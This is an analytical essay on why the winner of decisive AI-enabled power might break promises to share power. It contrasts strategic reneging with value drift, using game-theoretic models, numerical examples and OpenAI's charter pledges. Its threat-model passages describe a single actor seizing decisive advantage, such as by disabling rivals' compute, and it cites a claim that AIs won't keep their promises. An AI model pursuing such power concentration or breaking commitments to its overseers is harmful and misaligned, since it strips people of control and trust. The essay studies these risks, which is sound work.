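# Broken promises after winning decisive AI power: changed incentives or changed values

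## Promises made before decisive AI power is won

In discussions of advanced AI, decisive power means an advantage so large that no one else can coerce or remove whoever holds it. The holder might be a government, a company or a small group inside one of them. Some people who think AI could give someone such an advantage want the contenders to promise beforehand that the winner will share its power and leave the largest questions of value to joint deliberation later.

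The winner could break its promise because it no longer needs to keep it to get what it always wanted, or because holding power has changed what it wants. Political writers have worried about both possibilities for centuries, usually with kings and officials in mind. Unlike a king, the holder of decisive power by definition can't be deposed.

### How AI could produce a winner

The usual argument starts with research. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that the world's total research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive work that AI systems can do is growing more than 500 times faster than the human total. They get the AI figure by multiplying several trends. The computing power behind notable training runs has risen about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. Better algorithms cut the computation needed for the same performance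 roughly threefold a year. Anthropic, an AI developer, informally estimates that improvements after training, such as teaching a model to use tools, add perhaps another threefold. The combined effect is equivalent to training runs growing more than 30-fold a year.

If those trends hold until AI can replace human researchers, research as a whole would start to grow at roughly AI's pace. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that a century of technological progress would then probably fit into less than a decade. Mathematics and computer science would speed up most, while fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments, like drug development, would speed up less.

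Fast progress gives one actor power over the rest only if its lead compounds. This could happen because AI systems help to build their successors, so a developer with a small early lead may pull further ahead. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers this possibility for the United States. A country that alone possessed such systems might design new classes of weapon, carry out devastating cyberattacks or run highly skilled influence operations. In the most extreme case, it would also escape nuclear deterrence and gain what strategists call a decisive strategic advantage, the ability to "secure its preferred outcomes across all levers of power" and to keep that position indefinitely. Decisive power in the sense used here is a little easier to gain because it need not last forever. An actor can break its promise in the first year even if others will overtake it in ten.

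Patell and Guest are far from sure that any of this is possible. The capabilities are speculative, and a state would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation below the level it finds unacceptable. That would be very hard against a nuclear-armed opponent, because a few surviving warheads could keep the expected harm above that level. They cite forthcoming work by Coates, who judges that technical conditions make such an advantage unlikely even for the only country with powerful AI. A company would also have to overpower, capture or work with the government of the country where its offices and data centers are. Patell and Guest think closer ties between the American government and AI companies are quite possible, and note that Chinese military researchers already treated Google DeepMind's Go-playing system AlphaGo as an extension of American state power.

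The possibility is contested, but people who run AI companies discuss it openly. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* (October 2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had described to employees three proposals for developing AI safely, one of which ends with a single firm that "melts everyone else's GPUs" (the chips that AI runs on). In that scenario, according to Long Yue (2026) in the Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn, the first developer whose AI can improve itself uses the resulting economic strength to deprive all the others of computing power. Altman called this plainly bad, said he included it for completeness, and favored an international body modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Some employees heard a dig at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, so he may have had more than one reason for the remark. But a few weeks later, in a podcast interview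 covered by TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'* (2026), he publicly named one person, company or country getting "way too powerful" as one of two ways in which AI could go really wrong.

### Leaving the large questions for later

MacAskill and another philosopher, Toby Ord, have argued for a "long reflection", a period in which humanity is safe from immediate catastrophe and takes its time deciding what kind of future it wants. This is one well-known answer to what someone who wins decisive AI power should do next. Roughly, the winner would deal at once with whatever cannot wait, such as a rival's unsafe AI system or an engineered pathogen. They would hold off on decisions that would be hard to reverse, such as what rights digital minds should have or who owns the resources of space. Many people would then work through those questions together, with more time and better information, and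 the winner would accept the result.

The main reason for waiting is that the winner's values may be wrong in ways it can't yet see. MacAskill and Moorhouse list decolonization, second- and third-wave feminism, environmentalism, animal rights and the spread of universal human rights among the developments of the last hundred years. A winner who settled the large questions in 1925, even with good intentions, would have done so without most of these developments. Another reason is that the decisions affect everyone, and the winner is only one party.

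MacAskill and Moorhouse spend much of their paper arguing against leaving every problem to a later, wiser time when AI can help. They include agreements to share power among the things people can only arrange before anyone has won. They give the "veil of ignorance" as one reason for acting early. While nobody knows who will win, each contender can treat a sharing agreement as insurance against losing, but the winner has no use for that insurance once the result is known.

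After victory, the winner also decides which questions are urgent, so it could call almost any question urgent and keep the decision for itself. A promise to defer therefore has to cover how the winner sorts questions as well as how it shares decisions, and the sorting is much harder for outsiders to check.

Before victory, other parties can bargain with a contender, regulate it, sue it, refuse to sell it chips or, if they are states, threaten it. Contracts and constitutions work because somebody stands ready to enforce them. After victory, nobody can enforce them against the winner unless an arrangement from the earlier period still works. Without one, the deliberation depends on the winner's promise, and takes place only if the winner chooses to allow it.

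The promise also matters before anyone wins. Patell and Guest are mainly concerned with preventive war, in which a country strikes first because it expects a rival to gain overwhelming power and use it to threaten the country's survival. This danger exists even if decisive power is impossible, as long as a frightened government believes it is possible. A promise would lower the risk if that government could trust it, but would otherwise do little, even if the other side were sincere.

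### Two pledges from OpenAI

No company or government has yet had to keep a promise to defer, but a few have made similar pledges. The best known are in the OpenAI Charter, which, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026), OpenAI first published in April 2018. OpenAI promised to use any influence it gained over the deployment of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, for the benefit of all, and to avoid uses that "unduly concentrate power." It also promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project." The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

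The OpenAI Charter's pledge on influence is close to a promise to defer, since it applies after OpenAI has succeeded, but it leaves open who decides what benefits everyone. The assistance clause is a promise to give up the race and let someone else win. That promise is in some ways easier to keep, because OpenAI would still face rivals, courts and customers when it had to act. It is also easy to avoid, because the Charter names no outside judge of whether a rival is close enough, or safety-conscious enough, for the clause to apply.

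*OpenAI #16* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a *New Yorker* investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz into the history of OpenAI's merger clause. While the company was arranging Microsoft's 2019 investment, Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, put preserving the clause at the top of a list of safety demands, and Altman agreed. As the deal was closing, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger. By his account, Altman denied that the provision existed, so Amodei read it aloud and had another colleague confirm to Altman that it was there. Altman says he doesn't remember this, and Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, is not a neutral witness. If the account is right, OpenAI had given an outside investor the means to obstruct its promise about a year after making it.

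It would be rash to count on the assistance clause, although the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026. On April 26 of that year, Altman (2026) set out five principles in *Our principles*, none of them an assistance clause, and Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer competitor. In its June 2026 public policy agenda, OpenAI said the five principles guide its work. According to Long Yue, Altman also told staff in October that the company could not give ground to its competitors at present.

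In the newer principles, Altman promised that OpenAI would resist the consolidation of power in a few hands and would see to it that "key decisions about AI are made via democratic processes" and not by AI companies alone. This is closer to a promise to defer than the assistance clause was. He also wrote that OpenAI must be ready to update its positions, and promised to be open about when, how and why its operating principles change. That is honest, and perhaps sensible in a field that moves this fast, but it means OpenAI made the pledge while warning that it might revise it. By November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), Altman, his co-founder Greg Brockman and the company were arguing that, from a commercial point of view, competition "helps prevent a concentration of power." In 2018, by contrast, OpenAI had feared a late race without time for safety precautions,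 and had offered to drop out of one.

All of these changes happened while OpenAI had strong rivals and faced courts, regulators and investors. They show how a pledge can weaken under competition, but they offer much less evidence about what a company would do once it had no competitors left.

### What makes a promise credible

Patell and Guest define a commitment as a pledge to do something in the future, or to refrain from it. A commitment is credible if the people it is addressed to believe that its maker will keep it. Game theorists use a stricter standard, under which keeping the commitment must be the rational choice for its maker when the time comes. A promise can meet one standard but not the other. For example, people may believe a charming founder who will have every reason to break his promise, or doubt a government that would keep its promise.

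Someone can make a promise sincerely and still break it later. This is why people who want others to rely on them often use a commitment device, an arrangement made in advance that penalizes breaking the promise, makes breaking it impossible, or makes them less likely to want to break it. A borrower who pledges a house to the bank, for example, can lose it by defaulting. A smoker might ask friends not to keep cigarettes around, which works partly by keeping the smoker from wanting one. Devices that reduce the wish to break a promise are much harder to design for a government or a company.

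The kind of promise a winner would need depends on why it would break its word. Imagine a company that leads the field in AI. Its directors sign a promise to call a world assembly within two years of gaining decisive power, and to make no irreversible decisions about space or digital minds until the assembly has reported. The company wins, and the directors spend eighteen months preparing the assembly. Then they postpone it, and a year later they announce that they will settle the questions themselves.

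Two people who watched the directors sign disagree about why they broke their word. The first thinks the directors haven't changed, and kept their word only while investors, regulators and rivals could hurt them. The second thinks the directors meant every word, and would have been appalled by the announcement on the day they signed, but that more than two years of giving orders no one refused has changed their values.

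The first observer describes strategic reneging, in which incentives change and preferences stay the same. The second describes value drift, in which power changes what its holder ultimately wants. Patell and Guest make a similar distinction for states. In what they call the power shift problem, consequences that restrain a country today may look trivial beside what it could gain later. In the type shift problem, the country's intentions may change because new people take office or the old ones come to want other things. Either observer could cite Altman, who wrote in an April 2026 blog post quoted by Euronews that AGI has a "ring of power" to it that "makes people do crazy things," and that the only solution was to share the technology widely so that no one has the ring.

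The assembly doesn't meet in either case, but the disagreement matters to anyone who still has time to prepare. If the first observer is right, it would help to find penalties that would still hurt a winner, or to take the decision out of its hands before it wins. It would also help to know what the directors really want, since directors who preferred to share power would go on preferring it. If the second observer is right, choosing sincere directors helps less than it seems to, and a penalty large enough to deter them when they sign may not deter them once their values have changed. Someone would then have to protect the directors' judgment while they hold power, or make sure that they never hold so much of it. These protections would have to let the directors change their minds for good reasons, because the assembly is supposed to give them some.

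## Strategic reneging: the same preferences under new incentives

The observer who thinks the directors' values never changed doesn't have to call them liars. A promise can be the best plan when someone makes it and a poor one when it falls due, even if that person's aims stay the same. Economists call this time inconsistency. The problem doesn't depend on greed, since the classic examples involve a government that wants only what is good for its citizens.

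### Promises that have already done their work

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, imagine a flood plain where the government would rather nobody built houses. Announcing that it will never pay for dams and levees there would keep people out if they believed it. But once houses are there, the government would rather protect them than let them flood, and it will pay to do so. Builders expect this, so they build. The government ends up paying to protect houses it didn't want, though its preferences haven't changed. A law against building there would have served it better.

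Patents raise the same difficulty. Before an invention exists, a government has good reason to promise the inventor a monopoly, because the expected profits give the inventor a reason to fund the research. Once the invention exists, letting everyone copy it would do more good.

Kydland and Prescott explain this with a two-period model. The government chooses a policy in each period, π₁ and then π₂, and the public responds with x₁ and x₂. How good the outcome is depends on all four. People choose x₁ partly by guessing what π₂ will be, so a government that plans everything at the start considers both the direct effect of π₂ in the second period and the effect that expecting it has on x₁. By the second period, x₁ has already been chosen. A government that works out its best policy again at that point considers only what π₂ can still affect, and usually chooses a different π₂. The two choices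 match only if expectations of π₂ didn't influence x₁, or if x₁ made no difference to the outcome.

A promise to defer has the same structure. Before victory, the promise helps whoever makes it, because a rival may race less recklessly or a frightened government may hold off an attack. After victory, the winner already has those benefits, and keeping the promise would only constrain it.

Kydland and Prescott stress that their government takes the whole future into account each time it decides, so shortsightedness isn't the cause of the reneging. They also mention an older problem, studied by the economist Robert Pollak, in which a plan fails because successive generations have different preferences. That problem is much closer to value drift than the flood plain case, where the government's preferences stay the same throughout.

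The usual remedy is reputation. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, explains that a policymaker who faces the same public repeatedly, and cares enough about the future, may stick to an announced policy even though nothing binds them to it. A central bank that surprises people with inflation this year faces a suspicious public next year. A winner has much less to fear from suspicion, because it may never again need anyone to believe it.

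### A rival that is about to get stronger

Kydland and Prescott's government is no more powerful in the second period than in the first. Political scientists who study war have worked out what happens when power does shift. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why states fight even though war is costly and some peaceful bargain should leave both sides better off. Part of his answer is that a state whose power is growing can't commit itself not to use that power later. He assumes that both sides understand each other's motives perfectly and that those motives never change.

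Fearon's example is Russia before 1914. German leaders feared the growth of the Russian army, and a stronger Russia could have pursued a more aggressive policy in the Balkans that might have destabilized Austria-Hungary. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in return for being left alone, but Fearon thinks such a deal would have been so plainly unenforceable that it wasn't worth proposing. Once Russia was stronger, it would have pursued a somewhat more aggressive policy because Austria-Hungary would have had to accept it, whether or not Russia wanted to conquer Austria-Hungary. Fearon claims only that this made German leaders more willing to risk war, not that it caused the war by itself.

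Suppose, for example, that two patient states are equally likely to win a war that would destroy a fifth of what they are fighting over. Fighting now is worth an average of 40% of the original total to each, while a permanent equal split is worth 50%, so they should be able to agree. Now suppose one state's chance of winning is about to jump to 90%. After that, it could expect 72% from fighting (90% of the surviving four-fifths) and wouldn't settle for less. The other state would then get at most 28%, so it would rather fight now for an expected 40%, even though both states would prefer the equal split. If the jump were only to 70%, the declining state could still get up to 44% and would keep the peace.

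*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) gives the general condition behind this example. For very patient states, bargaining breaks down when D(1 − d) > d, where D is the jump in the rising side's chance of winning and d is the fraction that war destroys. Powell finds the same mechanism in models of coups, transitions to democracy and long civil wars. In all of them, if power shifts far and fast enough, the formerly weak side will want to break its promises, and the other side knows it. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to the period before one state develops superintelligence and concludes that the risk of a pre-emptive war is significant.

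Reputation may not help here even if the parties expect to meet many times. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than have a shoot-out, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated meetings don't make them trustworthy, because whoever gets shot can't retaliate.

Inside a country, the corresponding hope, sometimes called the political Coase theorem, is that if bargaining costs nothing, people should agree on efficient policies no matter who has power, since the losers could always pay the powerful to give up a wasteful policy. Daron Acemoglu, in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003), argued that these bargains fail because no outside body can enforce them against whoever controls the state. A ruler can take the payment and keep power anyway, and the other side can refuse to pay once the ruler has given up power.

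That second possibility matters for a winner considering sharing power, because it has to trust the people it shares with. The directors in the earlier example might cancel their assembly because they expect the delegates to put them on trial. This would still be strategic reneging, because they already wanted to stay out of prison when they signed.

A laboratory test, *The Political Coase Theorem*, broadly supports this account. When participants had more ways to commit themselves, they reached better collective outcomes, even when this required redistributing political power. That is good evidence for the mechanism, although no laboratory can make a participant so powerful that no one else can constrain them.

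### What has to be true for the argument to work

Fearon knew perfectly well that intentions can change. He set the possibility aside in order to show that trust can fail without it.

Fearon and Powell also assume foresight. If everyone can see that the winner will break its promise, nobody relies on it, and the result is a war or a reckless race rather than a betrayal. A betrayal requires that somebody trusted too much, or had so little choice that even a doubtful promise was worth taking. The winner may also have misjudged, since people are not always good at predicting what they will do when no one can stop them.

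The remaining assumption is that enforcement weakens as the winner grows stronger. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, models this for humans bargaining with AI systems, and notes that if AI remains a tool, the stronger party is the people who control it. The weaker side may have leverage because the stronger side needs what it supplies, or because it can do damage. Both kinds of leverage depend on their size relative to the stronger side's output. Suppose the stronger side would lose a fifth of its output without the weaker side's cooperation, and the weaker side could destroy a further tenth. If the stronger side cares only about itself, it will give up at most 30% of the resources to keep the peace. If it then automates the work it used to depend on, and its output grows a hundredfold while the possible damage stays the same, it will give up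 at most 0.1%.

Mohseni assumes that leverage shrinks in this way and does not derive it. Leverage might not shrink if the weaker side's ability to do damage grew along with everything else, or if the winner still needed something that only others could provide. In *IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) found an arrangement in which the laggard keeps some leverage: the leader shares some technology, and the laggard agrees not to pursue another kind. This deal can hold where a promise of payment would not, because the laggard can always start racing again. But when the rewards for coming first are high, it works only if the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large, which excludes cases where the leader has decisive power.

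### Two powers and 10,000 units

A believable promise could be very valuable as insurance against losing. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives an example with the United States and China. Each controls 10 units of resources today. One will gain decisive power and end up with 10,000 units, while the other will fall to 1, and each thinks it is equally likely to win or lose. They could instead agree now to have 5,000 units each.

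The gamble also yields about 5,000 units on average, but the deal is better for both countries under Forethought's assumption that they care about orders of magnitude. Going from 10 units to 100 is then as good as going from 100 to 1,000, which economists call logarithmic utility. On a base-10 scale, 10,000 units count as 4 and 1 unit counts as 0. The gamble therefore averages 2, the same as a guaranteed 100 units, while the deal offers each side fifty times as much.

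The benefit of a deal shrinks as one side becomes more likely to win. Forethought measures it by giving each side just enough to make it prefer a deal and counting what is left over. At even odds, 9,800 of the 10,000 units are left over. If one side has a 90% chance of winning, 6,016 are left, and at 99%, 879 are left. A country would accept an equal split until it thought its chance of winning was above roughly 92%.

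Once the race is over, the winner can keep the deal and have 5,000 units or break it and have 10,000. On the same scale, these are worth 3.7 and 4, so it gains 0.3 by defecting. That is much less than the 1.7 the deal was worth to it beforehand (3.7 against the gamble's 2). A moderate penalty would outweigh the gain from defecting if anyone could still impose one. Forethought points out that sanctions and a bad reputation don't matter to a country that can win decisive power by breaking the deal. Forethought is still more hopeful than not about enforcement, but it is counting on methods that nobody has tried.

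### A winner with 100 units

Neither country in Forethought's example cares at all how the other fares. Most people who promise to share power presumably care somewhat, so the simple example below uses a winner that does. Its numbers are only illustrative.

Suppose the winner holds 100 units of resources and has promised to hand over 50. Its utility is

ln(kept) + a × ln(given),

where ln is the natural logarithm and a is the weight it puts on what everyone else receives. With a = 1, it would share equally without any promise. With a close to 0, it would keep nearly everything. In general it likes best to keep 100/(1 + a) units.

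If a = 0.25, the winner would most like to keep 80 units and give away 20, which is less than the 50 it promised but still a substantial gift. Keeping the promise gives it a utility of ln(50) + 0.25 × ln(50), or about 4.89. Keeping 80 gives it ln(80) + 0.25 × ln(20), or about 5.13. Breaking its word therefore gains it about 0.24, the same as if it kept 27% more and gave away the same amount.

The contender also faces an expected penalty for breaking its promise, which is the chance of punishment multiplied by how severe it would be. Suppose this penalty is 0.5 while rivals and courts still have power over the contender, and 0.1 after it has won.

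| | Keep the promise (50 kept, 50 given) | Break it (80 kept, 20 given) |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 4.89 | 5.13 |
| Before victory, penalty 0.5 | 4.89 | 4.63 |
| After victory, penalty 0.1 | 4.89 | 5.03 |

The winner keeps its promise when the penalty is 0.5 and breaks it when the penalty is 0.1, although a is 0.25 in every row. Someone who watched this actor behave well for years under the larger penalty would have learned very little about what it would do under the smaller one.

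The winner may also have been sincere when it promised. Suppose two contenders have this same utility function and even odds of winning. Without a promise, each has a 50% chance of winning and keeping 80, with a utility of 5.13, and a 50% chance of losing and receiving 20, with a utility of about 4.09. The average is 4.61. A guaranteed equal split gives each of them 4.89, so each gains about 0.28 from a promise that binds them both. The winner would later gain 0.24 by breaking it.

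A drop from 0.5 to 0.1 is plausible. Patell and Guest consider the penalties a government faces for breaking its word to a foreign adversary. Voters at home might not want to punish their leaders for a betrayal that appeared to benefit the country. Other states usually hold a government to account the next time they deal with it, but they can do so only if they still have the opportunity. If the winner's lead is temporary, they may get that opportunity, and the penalty will fall by less. A winner that expects to lose its advantage in ten years has some reason to treat people carefully until then.

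### What if the winner simply keeps its word?

In game theory, a person can want to keep promises just as they can want money, so this account is less cynical than it may seem. That preference can explain why many people repay debts that no court would make them repay, and why some officials resign rather than break a public pledge.

In the 100-unit example, let h be the utility the winner would lose from knowing that it had broken its word. It breaks the promise only if the gain of 0.24 is larger than h and the outside penalty combined. After victory, with a penalty of 0.1, an h of a little over 0.14 is enough to stop it from breaking the promise. This does not require exceptional honesty, since a winner with that h would give up about 13% of what it keeps to avoid being a promise-breaker. With no outside penalty, the figure would be about 21%.

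Unlike any outside penalty, honesty also doesn't depend on anyone else being strong. Whether it can withstand much larger stakes depends on what the winner wants. With the logarithmic utility used here, breaking the promise gains 0.24 whether there are 100 units to divide or 100 million, so a fixed distaste for lying, h, works equally well in both cases. But if the winner values each extra unit equally, perhaps because it wants to fill as much of space as possible with its favorite kind of society, the gain grows with the total and eventually exceeds any fixed h.

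There are also historical reasons for doubt. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, If Anyone Builds It's online supplement to a book on the dangers of superintelligence, offers an evolutionary account of human honor. A good reputation helps people only in the long run, and evolution had no easy way to make them keep only the promises that affected their reputations. People evolved a general dislike of lying and cheating, so they sometimes keep promises that do them no good. The supplement argues that this dislike often doesn't stop people from breaking promises when they are much stronger than the other side. European colonists broke treaties with Native American tribes once the tribes could no longer resist, and people who rose to power have often betrayed backers they no longer needed. The supplement adds that the Europeans mostly kept their agreements in some other cases.

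These examples show that honor can fail across a large gap in power, but not how often it does. The treaties are also weak evidence about any one person's honesty, because the officials who broke a treaty were often not the ones who had signed it. This turnover is itself a problem for a company or a government, because its h depends on who is in charge. In a model Stokey analyzes, farsighted and shortsighted governments replace each other at random, and the possibility of a shortsighted government changes how the public behaves and makes the farsighted government's job harder. People may likewise distrust an honest director's promise because they worry about the next director.

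They may also be unable to tell whether this director is honest. Patell and Guest point out that an aggressive state could feign restraint until it had won, then break its promise. A contender with an h of 0.3 and one with an h of 0 will both sign the promise and say they mean it. Even honesty protects only against what the winner regards as a breach. The directors who postponed their assembly may have told themselves that taking time to prepare was part of keeping the promise properly, and felt no guilt until the final announcement.

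Even real honesty may not last. Say h is 0.2 when the winner signs, and the outside penalty falls to 0.1 after victory. Their sum, 0.3, is more than 0.24, so the winner keeps its promise despite the change in incentives. Then several years of unchallenged power wear h down to 0.05. The total is now 0.15, and the winner breaks its promise. If it had only ever cared about its reputation and stopped being careful once reputation no longer mattered, its preferences would be unchanged and this would be strategic reneging. But if it used to value honesty for its own sake and no longer does, its values have drifted, even though a is still 0.25.

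## Value drift: power changes what the holder wants

In the 100-unit example, the winner's values are a, the weight it puts on what other people receive, and h, its dislike of breaking its word. The outside penalty and the number of units describe its situation. Strategic reneging requires only a change in the situation. Value drift here means that holding power changes a, h, or something else the winner wants for its own sake.

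Value drift is a change in what the holder of power ultimately wants, not just in how they plan to get it. Suppose a director promised to hold an assembly in Geneva because she wanted people to have a say in their future. She could move it online so that more people can attend without her values changing. But her values have drifted if she now only wants people to be comfortable, even if she goes on to hold the assembly on time.

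Value drift can happen at any speed, as long as the change lasts and comes from power. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, notes that values can change gradually or abruptly, for a long or short time, and because of outside forces, inner ones or nothing in particular. Economists use the phrase "changing tastes" more loosely. Shefrin (2025) explains that when they speak of changing utility functions, they typically mean that people appear to change their minds, for instance by repeatedly putting off the same task. Much of their work on the subject is therefore about people whose values, in the sense used here, stay the same.

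### Parfit's young Russian

*Parfit and the Russians* (Beck, 1989) quotes a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit's book *Reasons and Persons*, in which a man prepares for a change in his own values. A young Russian in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should regard the man who is asking as a "corrupted later self". After he inherits, his ideals fade and he asks for her consent, but she refuses.

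In Kydland and Prescott's flood-plain example, the government's aims never change, but it still has to bind itself because people decide where to build by guessing what it will do later. Nobody makes such decisions based on the Russian's plan, and the peasants may not even know about it. If he kept his ideals, he would give the land away on the day he inherited it, without needing a document.

Afterwards, a government that is paying for levees can still wish that a law had bound it from the start, whereas the middle-aged Russian landowner wishes he had never signed. An economist can predict the government's change of policy from its incentives, but predicting the landowner's change of heart requires evidence about what happens to people who acquire land or power. Psychologists have tried to gather such evidence in the laboratory.

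The Russian gives a veto to his wife, whose values he expects to last. He doesn't rely on a fine, because a sum that would deter him as a young socialist might seem worth paying once he is a landowner who has grown fond of his estates. Beck points out that some twenty years will probably have passed, and the wife may have changed as much as her husband. He means this as an objection to Parfit's theory of personal identity, but it is also a practical problem for anyone who appoints a guardian. Beck adds that the husband keeps at least some of his memories, character traits and projects when he loses his socialism. One changed value can be enough for value drift, so it doesn't require Parfit's idea that the young man has ceased to exist. Whether the young man had any right to bind the older one is a separate question.

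The Russian in Parfit's case has promised the peasants nothing. The Prindle Institute (2022), an ethics center, applied the case to Bill Gates's pledge to give away his fortune. It observes that people can ordinarily revoke a personal pledge by themselves, but need the other person's consent to get out of a promise. A promise to defer is made to other people, so a winner whose values have drifted still owes them what it promised, even if it can no longer see why it agreed.

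### Other ways to change one's mind

Suppose the directors discover that a hostile government has bribed half the delegates, and they cancel the assembly. They still want a fair deliberation, and they would have added a clause about bribery if they had known about the bribes when they signed. Only their beliefs have changed, not their values. One way to check is to imagine going back to the day they signed and telling them everything they have learned since. If they would have approved of the cancellation then, there is no need to suppose that power has changed what they want.

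A passing temptation is different, because the person really wants something else for a while. In *Ethics, Law, and Self-Command*, the economist Thomas Schelling describes decisions in which a person's preferences when acting differ from their earlier ones. Such people know how they will choose later, and would choose differently if they could decide in advance. His examples include spending binges and stage fright.

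That description also fits the Russian, whose new preference lasts much longer. While the Sirens sing, Ulysses begs his crew to untie him from the mast, but soon afterwards he is glad they didn't. In *Ulysses Unbound*, the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc (2026) says he often asks his graduate students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. They have a fairly good answer, because Ulysses wants to be kept tied up before he hears the Sirens and still thinks it was right once he has sailed past them. The Russian's wife gets no such confirmation, since her husband spoke as a socialist for only a few years and may speak as a landowner for decades.

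Some temptations come back so regularly that they look like a lasting change in what a person wants. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) studied people who give a benefit less weight the further away it is. He showed that they will keep to their plans at every later date only if each further year of delay reduces the weight by the same proportion. Strotz thought most people naturally give extra weight to benefits that are close.

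The directors might put off their assembly for this reason. Say they give full weight to this year, a weight of 0.5 to next year and 0.4 to the year after. Holding the assembly makes them worse off by 10 in the year it meets and better off by 15 a year later. A year ahead, it is worth 0.4 × 15 − 0.5 × 10 = 1 to them, so they plan to hold it. When the year arrives, it is worth 0.5 × 15 − 10 = −2.5, so they move it to the following year, where it is again worth 1. They can keep postponing it forever, each year sincerely intending to hold it the next.

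Strotz says someone who abandons a plan in this way has neither learned anything new nor had an unexpected change of taste. He also calls them a different person with a new discount function, but the new function is only the old one moved forward in time. Anyone who knew the directors' three weights on the day they signed could have predicted every postponement. This isn't value drift, and it has little to do with power, since a village hall committee could put off its annual meeting for the same reason.

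Jon Elster (2000) distinguishes all these cases in *Ulysses Revisited*, the opening chapter of his book *Ulysses Unbound*, which also has a section on variations of the Russian nobleman case. He says people bind themselves to guard against passion, a change of preference, and two kinds of time inconsistency. The directors' repeated postponements are the kind that comes from discounting, and the flood plain is the kind that comes from strategic behavior. The distinction affects which remedies are worth trying. One that Elster lists is making an option available only after a delay. A week's delay would defeat many passions, but it would make no difference to a landowner who has wanted to keep his land for ten years.

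It is harder to tell drift from a change in incentives that leaves values the same. A politician who answered every letter when she needed votes, and answers none now that she has a safe seat, may never have cared about the letters. Stigler and Becker argued in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* that economists should treat tastes as stable and explain changes in behavior through prices and incomes. On their account, even an acquired taste is a kind of skill. Someone who listens to a lot of music learns to get more enjoyment from each hour of it, while their basic desire for that enjoyment stays the same. Similarly, a winner might get better at enjoying command without any change in their basic desires.

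A clever enough economist could probably redescribe any case of value drift like this, but that would make little difference to someone designing a promise that lasts. They need to know whether the winner would behave as before if the old penalties came back. The politician would start answering letters again if her seat became marginal. A winner that had come to like command enough would keep it even if the penalties returned, so it counts here as having drifted.

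Strotz made a similar distinction between two results of a thrifty upbringing. Some people learn thrift so well that their tastes change, and they no longer feel any pull toward spending everything at once. Others only learn to behave consistently, and they occasionally go on a spree. A director who learned to share power without coming to prefer it might stop sharing it after victory, even though what he wants has not changed.

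Finally, value drift differs from reflective change. A winner might promise to divide its resources equally among the people now alive, then conclude after years of argument that animals and digital minds count too, and want to set some of the resources aside for them. The winner then has a new goal, not just a new belief about how to reach its old one. But it changed its goal because it found the arguments persuasive, and its power only gave it time to consider them.

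A rough test of whether power changed a winner's values is to ask whether someone with the same information, who heard the same arguments but held no power, would have changed in the same way. If a winner reads a great deal of philosophy and concludes that it deserves 80 of the 100 units, but equally well-read people with no stake in the matter find the argument weak, it is reasonable to suspect that having power led the winner to that conclusion. The test isn't conclusive, because nearly everyone has a stake in how a winner divides its resources, and some of the winner's information may be secret.

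### A sincere promiser

The contender in the earlier calculation, with a = 0.25, never wanted to give away half. Now suppose that a = 1, with the same utility function, ln(kept) + a × ln(given). This contender's favorite division is the one it promised, 50 units for itself and 50 for everyone else. Breaking the promise by keeping 80 would lower its utility from 7.82 to 7.38. Anyone who examined its values on the day it signed would correctly conclude that no penalty was needed to make it keep its promise.

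Then it wins, and years of power lower a to 0.1. It would now rather keep about 91 units and give away 9. Keeping the promise gives it 4.30 and breaking it gives 4.73, a gain of 0.43. Totals can't be compared across different values of a, but each gain can be compared with a penalty, because what the winner keeps has the same weight in every case.

| Weight on others (a) | Units the winner would like to keep | Gain from breaking the promise |
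|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 67 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 80 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | 91 | 0.43 |
| Close to 0 | Almost 100 | Almost 0.69 |

A cautious designer might add a penalty of 0.3 and make sure that it still applied after the victory. That would seem generous for a contender that now needs no penalty, and it would still work if a fell to 0.25, but it would fail if a fell to 0.1. A penalty that is large enough for the promiser's present values can therefore be far too small for its later ones.

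Even a completely selfish winner gains only ln(2), or about 0.69, because it can only double what it keeps, from 50 to 100. A penalty of 0.7 that survived victory would therefore deter the winner from breaking its promise, however little it came to care about others. But this depends on the winner disliking the penalty as much as it did before. If most of the penalty is disgrace, and the winner stops caring what people think of it, the penalty may shrink to almost nothing. Power might also make the winner want other people to have less, perhaps because they resisted it. Then a is negative, and with this utility function the gain from taking the last of what they have is unlimited.

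A contender that foresees all this might not want to win. In a 1976 paper on changing tastes, summarized in the University of Warwick's *Rational Individual Choice and Consequentialism*, the economist Peter Hammond distinguished exogenous changes, which happen whatever a person chooses, from endogenous ones, which depend on the person's choices. He also distinguished naive choosers, who plan as if their tastes will stay the same, from sophisticated ones, who expect the change and allow for it. Value drift through power is endogenous, since the contender brings it on by winning.

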